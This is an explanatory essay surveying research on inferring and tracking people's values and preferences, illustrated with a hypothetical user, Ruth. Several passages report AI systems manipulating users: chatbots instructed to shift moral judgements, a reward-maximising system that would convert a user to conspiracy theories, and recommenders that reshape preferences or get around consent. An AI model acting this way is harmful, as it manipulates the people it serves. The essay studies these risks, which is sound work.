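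Some errors came from the short recording period. One participant, recorded during spring break, said the insights described who she was at that moment but not how she saw herself. A pattern that recurs over four days may reflect a lasting value or a passing interest, and more layers of grouping can't distinguish the two without a longer record.

Another participant read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed, but not with the implication that this was a problem. The recording could show that the two activities competed for his time, but it was a normative assumption that research should take priority.

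### How people judged their own profiles

In the study by Yun and colleagues, 20 people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day, which had instructions to act as a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others. In a two-hour interview, they then judged what a language model had inferred from their conversations.

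In one test, participants rated four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, about topics such as wealth and community, by how much each answer sounded like them. Yun and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 percent:

| What the language model based its answer on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's conversations with Day | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
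| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's views | 35% |

The rating combined an answer's content and style. Some participants agreed with an answer but said they would never put it that way, and an answer that misstated someone's values could still score well if its tone was right.

The model also filled in the questionnaire on each person's behalf. It gave the same answer as the person 30 percent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64 percent of the time. Two people answering at random would come within one point of each other 44 percent of the time. When participants compared unlabelled charts of the two sets of results, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers.

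Some disagreements revealed problems with the questionnaire. One participant realised she had misread some of its questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle. In other cases, the model relied on weak evidence. It inferred that one man cared little about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

One participant rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 for her. She thought the model's score was fair because she cared about nature but did little for it. If she was right about herself, caring for nature was both a current value and an unmet ideal. The model's low score described her behaviour better than what she cared about.

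After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about people's perceptions, not the model's accuracy.

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) inferred values from people's existing conversations with friends, family and colleagues. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs, each from one relationship or group. The system split each log into separate conversations wherever there was a gap of more than two hours. A language model then rated how strongly the participant expressed each of ten Schwartz values in each conversation, or returned "no data". In pilot tests without that option, the model gave low ratings to values that had not come up. The system averaged the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship, giving more weight to conversations that the model judged informative.

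The profiles differed between relationships. Koo and colleagues held back some conversations and used the profiles to guess which relationship each one came from. They were right 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent by chance. Part of this difference may come from subject matter, since people probably discuss achievement more with an academic adviser than with a cousin.

Before seeing any results, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one person than another. Their non-neutral answers agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71 percent of the time. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each participant, so the result provides little evidence about small ones.

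Koo and colleagues don't treat any of these profiles as more authentic than the others. A conversation with an assistant is another such setting, so a profile based on it may describe the side Ruth shows to software. One of Yun and colleagues' participants compared herself to the moon, which shows observers only one side.

### Recognising oneself

People often accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. For example, "You have high standards, but you sometimes put off what matters most" would fit many people. One of Zhao and colleagues' insights, given to a PhD applicant, was that she took the initiative when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career. That may be true of her, but also of most PhD applicants.

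The more often people recognise themselves in false descriptions, the weaker recognition is as evidence that a description is true. Suppose a description is equally likely to be true or false, and people accept 80 percent of true ones. If they also accept 60 percent of false ones, Ruth's acceptance raises the probability that hers is true from 50 to only 57 percent. If they accept 20 percent of false ones, it raises the probability to 80 percent.

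Researchers can estimate how often people accept descriptions of someone else by mixing such descriptions in with their own. Zhao and colleagues compared insights only with plainer statements about the same person, so their ratings don't show how many insights would also have suited a stranger. Yun and colleagues' test was more informative because it included answers based on random and opposite values. Answers based on random values still scored about halfway up the scale, and some participants said these answers were general enough to fit almost anyone. Many participants easily spotted the answers based on opposite values, so a description of another participant would be a harder test.

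People may also be generous when they compare specific replies. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe a person's likely beliefs, goals and values in words before predicting that person's reply to a post. In a live test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then saw simulated replies. About 56 percent rated this model's reply "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own. On a separate set of Reddit replies, a language model that checked for the same key points gave it an average score of 26 percent. The two figures measure different things, so the people may have been lenient or the automatic judge strict.

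Explanations can influence people's judgements too. One of Yun and colleagues' participants had rated national security 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2. The model's explanation, written in his voice, was that he didn't really think about national security. The subject had never come up in his chats, but after reading the explanation he decided it was true. Koo and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting people's views before showing them anything, so the agreement they found is better evidence than if people had recognised their views in the model's output after seeing it.

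When people agree with a system's description of their values, this shows only that the description matches how they see themselves. If Ruth wrongly believes that she is patient with her mother, she will agree with a system that infers patience from her carefully worded messages. Rejecting a description doesn't prove it false either, because people may deny unflattering truths. Predicting what she does later would provide independent evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect predictions of behaviour don't determine a person's values.

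### Using a profile to give advice

An assistant with a good profile still has to decide which parts of it matter for a given question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, avoid inferring values from conversation and use answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. For each value v, they multiply the person's score u, measured relative to that person's own average, by the value's relevance r to the question:

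sᵥ = uᵥ × rᵥ

A language model sets r to 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then tells the assistant to favour the two values with the highest results, and to give less weight to relevant values that the person scored below average. Suppose Ruth asks whether to give up her evening clips for a course:

| Value | Ruth's score | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Independent thought | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
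| Caring for others | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

The assistant would favour pleasure and independent thought and play down achievement. It would ignore caring for others, although that is Ruth's highest score.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method with the profiles of 152 Americans and 1,501 invented dilemmas. The assistant's answers matched people's profiles better when it received only the relevant values rather than the full profile. Zhao and colleagues similarly gave their agent only the two most relevant insights for each task, because longer lists led to generic proposals. Poole and Jahanbakhsh got the closest match when they also trained small additions to the model for each value. Values concerned with personal success and power were the hardest to steer towards, perhaps because they conflict with the model's default tendencies.

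Advice that matches a person's profile more closely is not always better. Respondents to the questionnaire rate how similar a described person is to them. Ruth might truthfully answer that someone devoted to achievement is not much like her. The assistant would then give achievement little weight when she asks about the course, even if she is asking because she wants to become more like that person.

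## Estimating values that change over time

The methods so far treat Ruth's whole record as evidence about one set of values. If she cared little about lectures in January and a lot by June, an estimate from all six months won't describe her accurately in either month. A state-space model lets her hidden values change over time. It combines a transition rule, which gives the probability of each change in values from one period to the next, with a choice model, which links her behaviour in each period to her values at the time.

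In the simplest version, vₜ is how much more Ruth values lectures than clips in week t, and yₜ is what her behaviour that week suggests:

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + change (mean 0, variance q)

yₜ = vₜ + noise (mean 0, variance r)

A filter is a procedure that updates the estimate as each observation arrives. If the changes and the noise follow bell curves, the most accurate one is the Kalman filter:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (yₜ − old estimate)

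This is the shrinkage formula from the section on priors, with last week's estimate in place of the population mean. The weight K soon settles at a level that depends only on how fast values change relative to the noise:

K² / (1 − K) = q / r

Suppose r is 1 and the estimate has settled at −1, so the assistant thinks Ruth prefers clips. Then comes a week in which her behaviour suggests a value of 2:

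| Assumed typical change per week (√q) | K | Estimate after the odd week | Weeks of such behaviour before the estimate favours lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 8 |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

If the filter is set for slow change, it treats the week almost entirely as noise, which is right if Ruth had flu and her sister was choosing the videos. A filter set for fast change treats the week as a new preference, which is right if Ruth has decided to change how she spends her evenings.

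A long record can determine q and r if the model is correct. An unusually high week caused by noise is usually followed by a drop, while a real change persists. But this approach defines noise as whatever fades within a week and value as whatever lasts, so a lasting choice bias, such as one from a habit or a new screen layout, counts as a change in values.

### How fast preferences change

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data that could help set how quickly a model expects preferences to change. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to name six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rate them before the event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This suggests a transition rule in which preferences usually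 stay about the same but occasionally jump, so that a filter can ignore small fluctuations and still respond quickly after a major event.

Some of those movements may be inconsistent answers, though. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs.

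Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate choice model to each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less a person's models agreed. Noise alone would produce the same disagreement however far apart the sessions were, so this is evidence that people's way of deciding changed. However, some participants had come to consider fewer factors, perhaps because they had reflected or because they were bored with 60 comparisons a session. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore arbitrary ones, but they find that it is hard to tell from choices alone why people changed.

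### The lag of a running average

A simpler method is a running average, which moves the estimate a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the person's values at each step. Suppose for now that the system observes those values without noise, and that they drift by d per step. Each step adds d to the gap between values and estimate, and the update removes λ times the gap. The gap stops growing when the two are equal:

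λ × gap = d, so gap = d/λ

If Ruth's values drift by 0.01 a week and λ is 0.05, the estimate ends up 0.2 behind and matches her values from 20 weeks earlier.

Raising λ to 0.2 cuts the lag to 0.05 but makes the average more sensitive to noise. If the noise in each weekly observation has a standard deviation of 1, the random error in the estimate doubles from about 0.16 to 0.33, and the faster average is less accurate overall. A filter can avoid the lag by estimating the drift and adding it at every step, as long as the drift continues. A trend in someone's values does not necessarily show what they aspire to.

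### An assistant that pulls its user back

The estimate may also affect the person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that draws its user towards its own outdated picture of them. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the user best in current social conditions. For one user:

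change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. The full model adds random exploration and a pull towards the average of the user's social contacts.

Suppose E drifts by d per step. Once the system settles, V and M drift at the same speed but trail behind:

user's lead over the assistant's model = d/λ

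user's lag behind E = d(α + λ)/(λw)

The first formula is the lag of a running average. The second holds because experience has to move the user forward by d at each step and also make up for the assistant's backward pull of α × d/λ. With the default settings of Tomašev and colleagues (d = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), changing α gives:

| Assistant's influence α | User's lag behind E | Gap between user and assistant's model |
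|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The assistant's error about Ruth is the same in every row, so a developer who checked only that error could not tell an assistant with no influence from one that leaves her five times as far behind. Her values also drift at the same speed in every row, so the developer could not infer α from a record of steady drift either. Pausing the assistant in randomly chosen weeks might reveal α.

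Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the combined error of user and assistant always grows with α. They also describe a "trust trap" in their model, where people rely on an assistant that matches their values even if neither has kept up with changes in the world. In simulations with 1,000 user-assistant pairs, populations took longer to recover from a sudden change in E when α was high, especially if λ was low.

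The damage extends to social conditions if society's institutions adapt to what people value. If institutions adapt at the same rate w at which people learn, social conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. That fraction falls to a third if the assistants also have an influence of α = λ.

One remedy is to reduce α whenever the user is far from E. In a simulation, this alone left the assistant's model stuck at the old values, and the assistant later pulled the user back toward them. Raising λ at the same time largely solved the problem. But both adjustments require measuring how far the user is from E, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need a substitute for that measurement.

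The model also leaves out the inference problem, because the assistant updates M from the user's actual values, not from noisy behaviour. With noise, an assistant with a high λ would pull Ruth towards whatever mood she was in last week. Tomašev and colleagues give every user an assistant and the same parameters, and treat E as the right direction of change. They note that if society were drifting towards, say, weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that slowed the change in people's values might protect those rights.

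The main result follows almost directly from the assumption that assistants only ever pull people towards their past. The model shows what would happen if that were true, but finding out how strongly real assistants do this requires data.

### One changing record, several explanations

Suppose Ruth starts watching more lectures in March. At least five explanations fit her record:

| Explanation | What may have happened | A comparison that would help |
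|---|---|---|
| Changed values | She has come to care more about learning | Ask her, and test the other explanations |
| New information | She found out that the lectures are better than she expected | Give randomly chosen users accurate descriptions of the lectures |
| Habit | She watched a few by chance and now opens them automatically | Start lectures by default for random users, then stop and see how long the effect lasts |
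| Changed circumstances | A new job leaves her less tired in the evening | Study people whose working hours changed for reasons unrelated to their tastes |
| The system's influence | The assistant began listing lectures first | Keep the old order for a random group |

Economists have studied part of this problem for decades. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) asked why people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. The experience may change their preferences or circumstances, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that make some of them more likely to have the experience each time, so that the past experience predicts the later one without causing it, which he calls spurious state dependence.

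Heckman explains the difference with urns. In a version with viewing choices, each user draws a ball from a personal urn every evening, watches a clip if it is red or a lecture if it is black, and puts the ball back. If the urns contain different mixtures that never change, the users differ in lasting ways. If everyone starts with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls, past choices affect later ones. Either way, users who watched a clip yesterday are more likely to watch one today than users who watched a lecture.

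Pooling users can therefore make their choices look habitual. Suppose half of them choose clips 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, regardless of what they chose before. Across all users, the chance of a clip is 82 percent after a clip and 18 percent after a lecture, although nobody has a habit. Heckman's remedy is to follow the same people over time and estimate a separate starting tendency for each. A person's chance of drawing red rises over time if only red draws add balls to the urn, but stays constant if the urn is fixed.

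In data on married women's employment, Heckman found that past work made current work more likely for women beyond their childbearing years. Methods that didn't properly account for lasting differences between women greatly overstated this effect. The unmeasured differences also shifted over time. Heckman illustrates this with another urn, a version of a state-space model, in which some balls are replaced at random regardless of what the person draws.

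Sometimes even unlimited records of every person cannot show whether watching clips changes people's values or only reveals them. Suppose each person decides whether to watch a clip by drawing a ball from an urn, where red means watching and black means skipping. In one population, every urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. In a second population, the urns never change, and the share of red balls is spread evenly across people between 0 and 100 percent. The two populations produce any given set of records with exactly the same probability. In both, someone who has watched all of the first ten clips has an 11 in 12 chance of watching the next.

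An experiment could test whether the urns are fixed or past viewing changes later choices. The app might choose each person's first ten videos at random. Those videos will affect later choices only if past viewing matters, assuming that assigned videos affect people in the same way as chosen ones. Outside variation, such as an outage that removes lectures for two weeks, can serve the same purpose. Neither method would show whether a lasting effect was a habit or a new value. Moving the lecture button might help, if we assume that it disrupts an automatic habit more than a considered choice.

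### Influence from the system itself

Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that when a recommender keeps learning, it is hard to tell why its predictions improve. It may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

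A controlled comparison can isolate the system's part. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had instructions to shift their judgement, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The average ratings, on a nine-point scale, were:

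| Discussion | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| No moral discussion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, even without persuasion. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they would not show this effect, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as the explanation for the shift. The study was small, with 47 people returning for the follow-up, and covered only moral ratings. The comparison still gives better evidence of influence than any filter could, because a filter would have detected the shift without showing its cause.

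Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the persuasion. This is a problem for methods that rely on people's own accounts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for distorted values in real conversations and counts a case only if the user connects the change, or their regret about it, to something the AI said or did. This avoids blaming an AI for ordinary changes of mind, but it would probably miss changes like those in the experiment.

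### Modelling influence before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early method for predicting a recommender's influence on users before release. The method uses a state-space model in which the user's next state depends on what the recommender shows. A neural network reads a user's past options and choices and gives probabilities for that user's next preferences. An assumed choice model turns these into a prediction of the next choice, and training improves the prediction. A developer can then simulate a new recommender by generating recommendations, choices and updated preferences one step at a time.

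Carroll and colleagues compared the preferences that recommenders induced in simulation with "natural" ones, those users would develop if they saw random recommendations. They then penalised recommenders whose items were much more appealing under the induced preferences than under the natural ones. In simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. It scored 35 percent worse on this measure than one that looked only one step ahead, which scored 40 percent worse than one trained with the penalty.

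The learned model predicted preferences almost as well as the simulation's true rules did, but those tests can't show whether the assumed choice model fits real people. If the choice model leaves out habit, growing habits will appear as changing preferences in the network's estimates. Predictions about a new recommender also depend on having enough variety in what users saw in the old data.

Ashton and Franklin object that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gave Ruth a taste for lectures would incur the penalty even if she had hoped for that change. Ashton and Franklin propose learning what changes people want and asking for consent in advance, but admit that a system might get around this by first changing what people want.

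Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined which preferences should count. In their framework, a person's reward function depends on a cognitive state that the AI can change. For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one gives a reward of −100 by his original standards, and each later one gives +100 by his new standards. A system that maximizes the sum of these rewards will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that satisfying revealed preferences that depend on the system "shapes people rather than serving them".

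Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found serious weaknesses in all of them:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in their initial preferences |
| The person's as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
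| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Ignores delayed harm, such as clickbait that erodes trust |
| One privileged version of the person's | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version's, compared with doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

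The mathematics doesn't show which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could describe a welcome influence in a different story. If the story involved difficult novels instead of conspiracy theories, converting him might look like a good education.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran build on this framework in *Constructive Alignment*. They treat preferences as a hidden state with four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The person's beliefs form a separate hidden state. Both can change in response to what the AI does and how designers present it, such as through the wording of a question. Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for judging alignment over a whole interaction, because preferences emerge during it.

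Kanwal and Tran want a system to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the course of events when looking back from the end.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention.
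- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Looking back from the end gives authority to preferences that the system may have shaped, the same weakness Carroll and colleagues found in the standard based on final evaluations. Limiting the system's influence should reduce this danger, but Ashton and Franklin's objection that some people want to change also applies here.

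The formulas for bounded influence are also stricter than the description. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap between actual and baseline preferences over time and require the total to stay below a budget. A lasting change of 0.1 would use up a budget of 5 within 50 weeks. They also set a maximum gap at each step, which is meant to limit the speed of change but actually limits the total distance from the baseline, however slowly the person got there. If Ruth gradually became a devoted reader with the assistant's help, she could exceed both limits. Limiting how much the gap changes from one week to the next would come closer to the stated aim.

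Kanwal and Tran acknowledge leaving the baseline, distance measures and tolerances open. They suggest that in education a human tutor may be a better baseline than no intervention, and that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are heading towards addiction or violence. Choosing a baseline therefore involves a normative assumption about which changes are improvements. Estimating the baseline also requires evidence from outside the record, which contains only the preferences Ruth developed with the assistant.

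### Tests with long conversations

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can track users' changing preferences. Both use simulated people, because nobody knows exactly when a real person's preferences changed. In *VitaBench 2.0*, preferences appear, change and disappear over a long history. Signs of these changes, such as repeated attempts at something new or a gradual loss of interest, are spread across that history.

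The benchmark in *HorizonBench* simulates 360 users whose preferences change with life events over six months of conversation. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but doesn't say so. The model has to choose the best of five responses to a later question. When the preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference.

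Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent correctly, and ten scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Scores could fall that low because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, 25 percent of them would match the old preference. The average was 29.2 percent, and every model exceeded 25 percent. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so failing to notice change was a small part of the models' difficulty.

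A test with newer models suggests that the problem is more than poor memory. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent with the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores on those conversations by 22 and 11 points. Searching the history for relevant passages reduced the accuracy of all five models tested. A conversation about a promotion may never mention how the user likes to discuss philosophy, so a search for that preference won't find that conversation.

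The correct answers depend on another language model's predictions of how events change people. Li and colleagues checked these answers by showing three people the old preference and what the user said about the event. At least two of the three picked the intended new preference for 87 percent of 60 questions. This agreement is good, but they had to pick from five possible preferences and already knew an important event had occurred.

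Preferences also seem to change more often in the benchmark than in real life. They had changed in 59 percent of the benchmark's questions, whereas 17.5 percent of the events in the human study produced a large change of the kind Li and colleagues counted. The two percentages measure different things, but an assistant trained to do well on the benchmark might revise its view of Ruth too readily whenever she mentioned a new job.

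## Values a person is still trying to acquire

A state-space model tracks how a value Ruth already holds grows or fades. Her wish to become a serious reader is harder to model if she is still acquiring the value behind it, because a value she doesn't yet hold can't have affected anything in her record. A designer who wants the assistant to support this wish must first decide what the assistant should estimate.

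### Working to care about something new

Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to care about something whose value they only partly understand. One of its main examples is a music appreciation class with two kinds of student, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without understanding music, but Jane would refuse a shortcut that taught her nothing about it. She doesn't love music yet. She forces herself through symphonies, promises herself chocolate for listening a bit longer, and can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class.

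Jane's reason for listening to music is hard to state. "Because music is valuable in itself" would claim a love of music that she doesn't have, and "for the grade" would make her reason the same as Brad's. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that Jane acts on a single "proleptic" reason with two sides. One side reflects what appeals to her now, such as the grade, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. Callard argues that nobody could reach such a reason by extrapolating rationally from their current desires, because learning to value something new doesn't satisfy the values they already have. If so, even a perfect estimate of Ruth's current values would leave out the one she is trying to acquire.

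Many plans for self-improvement don't count as aspiration in this sense. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critique of the book, Wolfson (2024) notes that Callard excludes people who join a gym hoping to learn to love exercise if their original motive was health, which they already valued. By the same standard, Ruth would not be aspiring if she wanted to love novels only because reading helps her sleep.

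Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason, and gives his own running as an example. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He made himself run, it became easier, he noticed new things to enjoy, and eventually he loved running for its own sake. Ordinary desires explain each run he took before then. He also points out that an aspirant can copy people she respects and try to find out why they value something. Wolfson objects instead that Callard's aspirants hardly seem to want the thing they pursue. In his view, a real aspirant already has some acquaintance with it, and this motivates her to continue.

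If Katsafanas and Wolfson are right, an aspiration already includes other desires that support it, admiration for certain people, and some early enjoyment, all of which leave traces. A system could look for these traces in Ruth's record. But it could not infer from them what she will value once she is a serious reader, and Callard's argument still holds on that point.

### Choosing for a later self

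L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a related problem about choices such as whether to have a child. As Ji (2026) summarises in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a choice is epistemically transformative if the person can get the relevant knowledge only by having the experience, and personally transformative if the experience may change their preferences, values and identity. When a choice is both, the person making it can't fully evaluate the life it leads to.

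However, the change rarely happens all at once. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, describes how future parents fantasise about parenthood, read about it and watch other people's children, stopping and starting along the way. The decision is one step in this process, so a system that looked only for a decisive moment in Ruth's record would miss most of the evidence.

Richard Pettigrew spent over a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that such a person should take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves:

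V(option) = Σₛ P(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + α₃U₃(s)]

Each s is a possible outcome of the person taking the option, including how their values develop, and P(s) is the probability they now assign to it. U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the utilities that their past, present and future selves assign to that outcome. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to one.

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to spend this year's evenings on a reading course or on clips. If the course teaches her to love novels, she will later value the year at 10, and if it fails, at 0. She thinks it has a 70 percent chance of working, so its expected value to her future self is 7. Her present self values it at only 2, and her past self, who hated books, at 0. All three selves value a year of clips at 4. The weights then decide what she should do:

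| Weights on past, present and future | Value of the course | Value of the clips | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Clips |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Course |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Clips |

Nothing in Ruth's record determines these weights, so they are a normative assumption. The rule also needs every self's utilities to be on the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to averaging temperatures, which goes wrong if some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Halving all of the future self's utilities would leave that self's preferences unchanged. But with equal weights on the present and future, the course's score would fall to 2.75 and the clips' score to 3, so the clips would rank higher. As earlier sections explained, choices don't reveal the scale.

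Pettigrew also points out that the answer can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. In one of his examples, adopting a child called Sophie is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If the same person distinguishes between Sophie turning out introverted and turning out extroverted, the value of adopting falls to 0, although the person's beliefs and values haven't changed. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Ruth can't do this for novels, because she doesn't yet know what serious readers care about in them.

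### What the hidden variable could be

Ruth's wish to become a reader exists now, as does her partial grasp of what is good about reading. A system can treat both as latent variables in the usual sense. The value she would hold at the end is a forecast, and the forecast depends on what she does and on how the assistant treats her. A designer could aim at any of four things:

| Target | Data that bear on it | Prior it needs |
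|---|---|---|
| Her stated ideal | What she says she wants to become, and whom she admires | What people usually mean by such words |
| The trend in her values, continued | Changes in what she chooses and enjoys | How values usually develop |
| What she would want if better informed | Her reactions to facts and samples, and the later views of people who started out like her | How she would respond to knowledge and experience she lacks |
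| A direction of learning with an open end | What she notices, which mistakes she corrects, which next step she picks | Which changes count as learning |

Using Ruth's stated ideal respects her authority over her own life, but the ideal is very vague. A "serious reader" might be someone who finishes the classics, someone who rereads a few books slowly, or someone who can argue about them. Ruth can't say which she means, because she would need more experience as a reader to see the difference. A language model would probably interpret the phrase the way most people do. Her ideal may also change as she learns. If she discovers by autumn that she loves essays and finds long novels dull, an assistant that still uses the ideal she stated in spring will treat this change as a failure to live up to it.

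Reaching a stated ideal can be disappointing. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, who wants to write a great novel. She knows that writing it will raise her literary standards, and that the finished book will meet her present standards but not her new ones. She'll regret her choice whether or not she writes it.

Extrapolating a trend avoids relying on Ruth's words, but the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose she read for 20 minutes a week at first and reads for 50 minutes ten weeks later. A straight line puts her at 206 minutes a week in another year. A curve in which each ten-week gain is half the previous one levels off near 80. Ten weeks of noisy data would hardly be enough to tell which curve is right. If her viewing of clips is rising faster than her reading, the same method implies that she is becoming devoted to clips. Extrapolation can also mislead during the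 stage when reading is hardest, since an aspirant who struggles may read less for a while without giving up.

The third target, what Ruth would want if she knew more, works best when the obstacle is a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it barely affects their health. It leaves open whether an AI system should serve what this person wants or what they would want with more accurate beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call using informed preferences a partial solution. It handles people who change their minds because they learn facts, discover what they enjoy or think harder about what they value.

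Ruth mainly lacks experience. She could learn the plot, length and reputation of every novel in the library without coming any closer to loving one. A modeller might use other people's experience instead, but people who finish a long novel are a self-selected group. Suppose 100 people like Ruth start one, 30 finish it, and 27 of those are glad they did. The success rate among finishers is 90 percent, but nobody knows how many of the 70 who gave up would have been glad if they had continued, so the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 27 to 97 percent. The modeller can narrow this range only with a prior about the people who gave up.

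There may also be no single informed version of Ruth. A year of good teaching might give her a love of novels or an equally well-informed love of film, depending on the teacher. Both later selves would know things she doesn't know now, but more information wouldn't show which she should become.

Leaving the end open comes closest to Callard's description. The system would estimate which way Ruth's appreciation is developing and suggest a good next step, without predicting where she will stop. It might detect that in March she judged stories only by their endings, and that by June she was comparing narrators and asking why one seemed unreliable. If she then moved from novels to essays, the system would revise its estimate without counting the move as a failure.

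This flexibility makes the estimate hard to test, because almost any later choice can look like the next step in some direction. The estimate also needs a normative assumption about which changes count as learning. A man becoming absorbed in conspiracy theories also notices new details, corrects his mistakes by his new community's standards and asks for more. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, a chapter of Callard's book, holds that people can't learn a value that isn't there, so a pursuit that leads to nothing of value, such as becoming a gangster, can't be an aspiration. That would exclude the conspiracy theorist, but only after somebody had judged his beliefs worthless, and that judgement can't be inferred from his behaviour.

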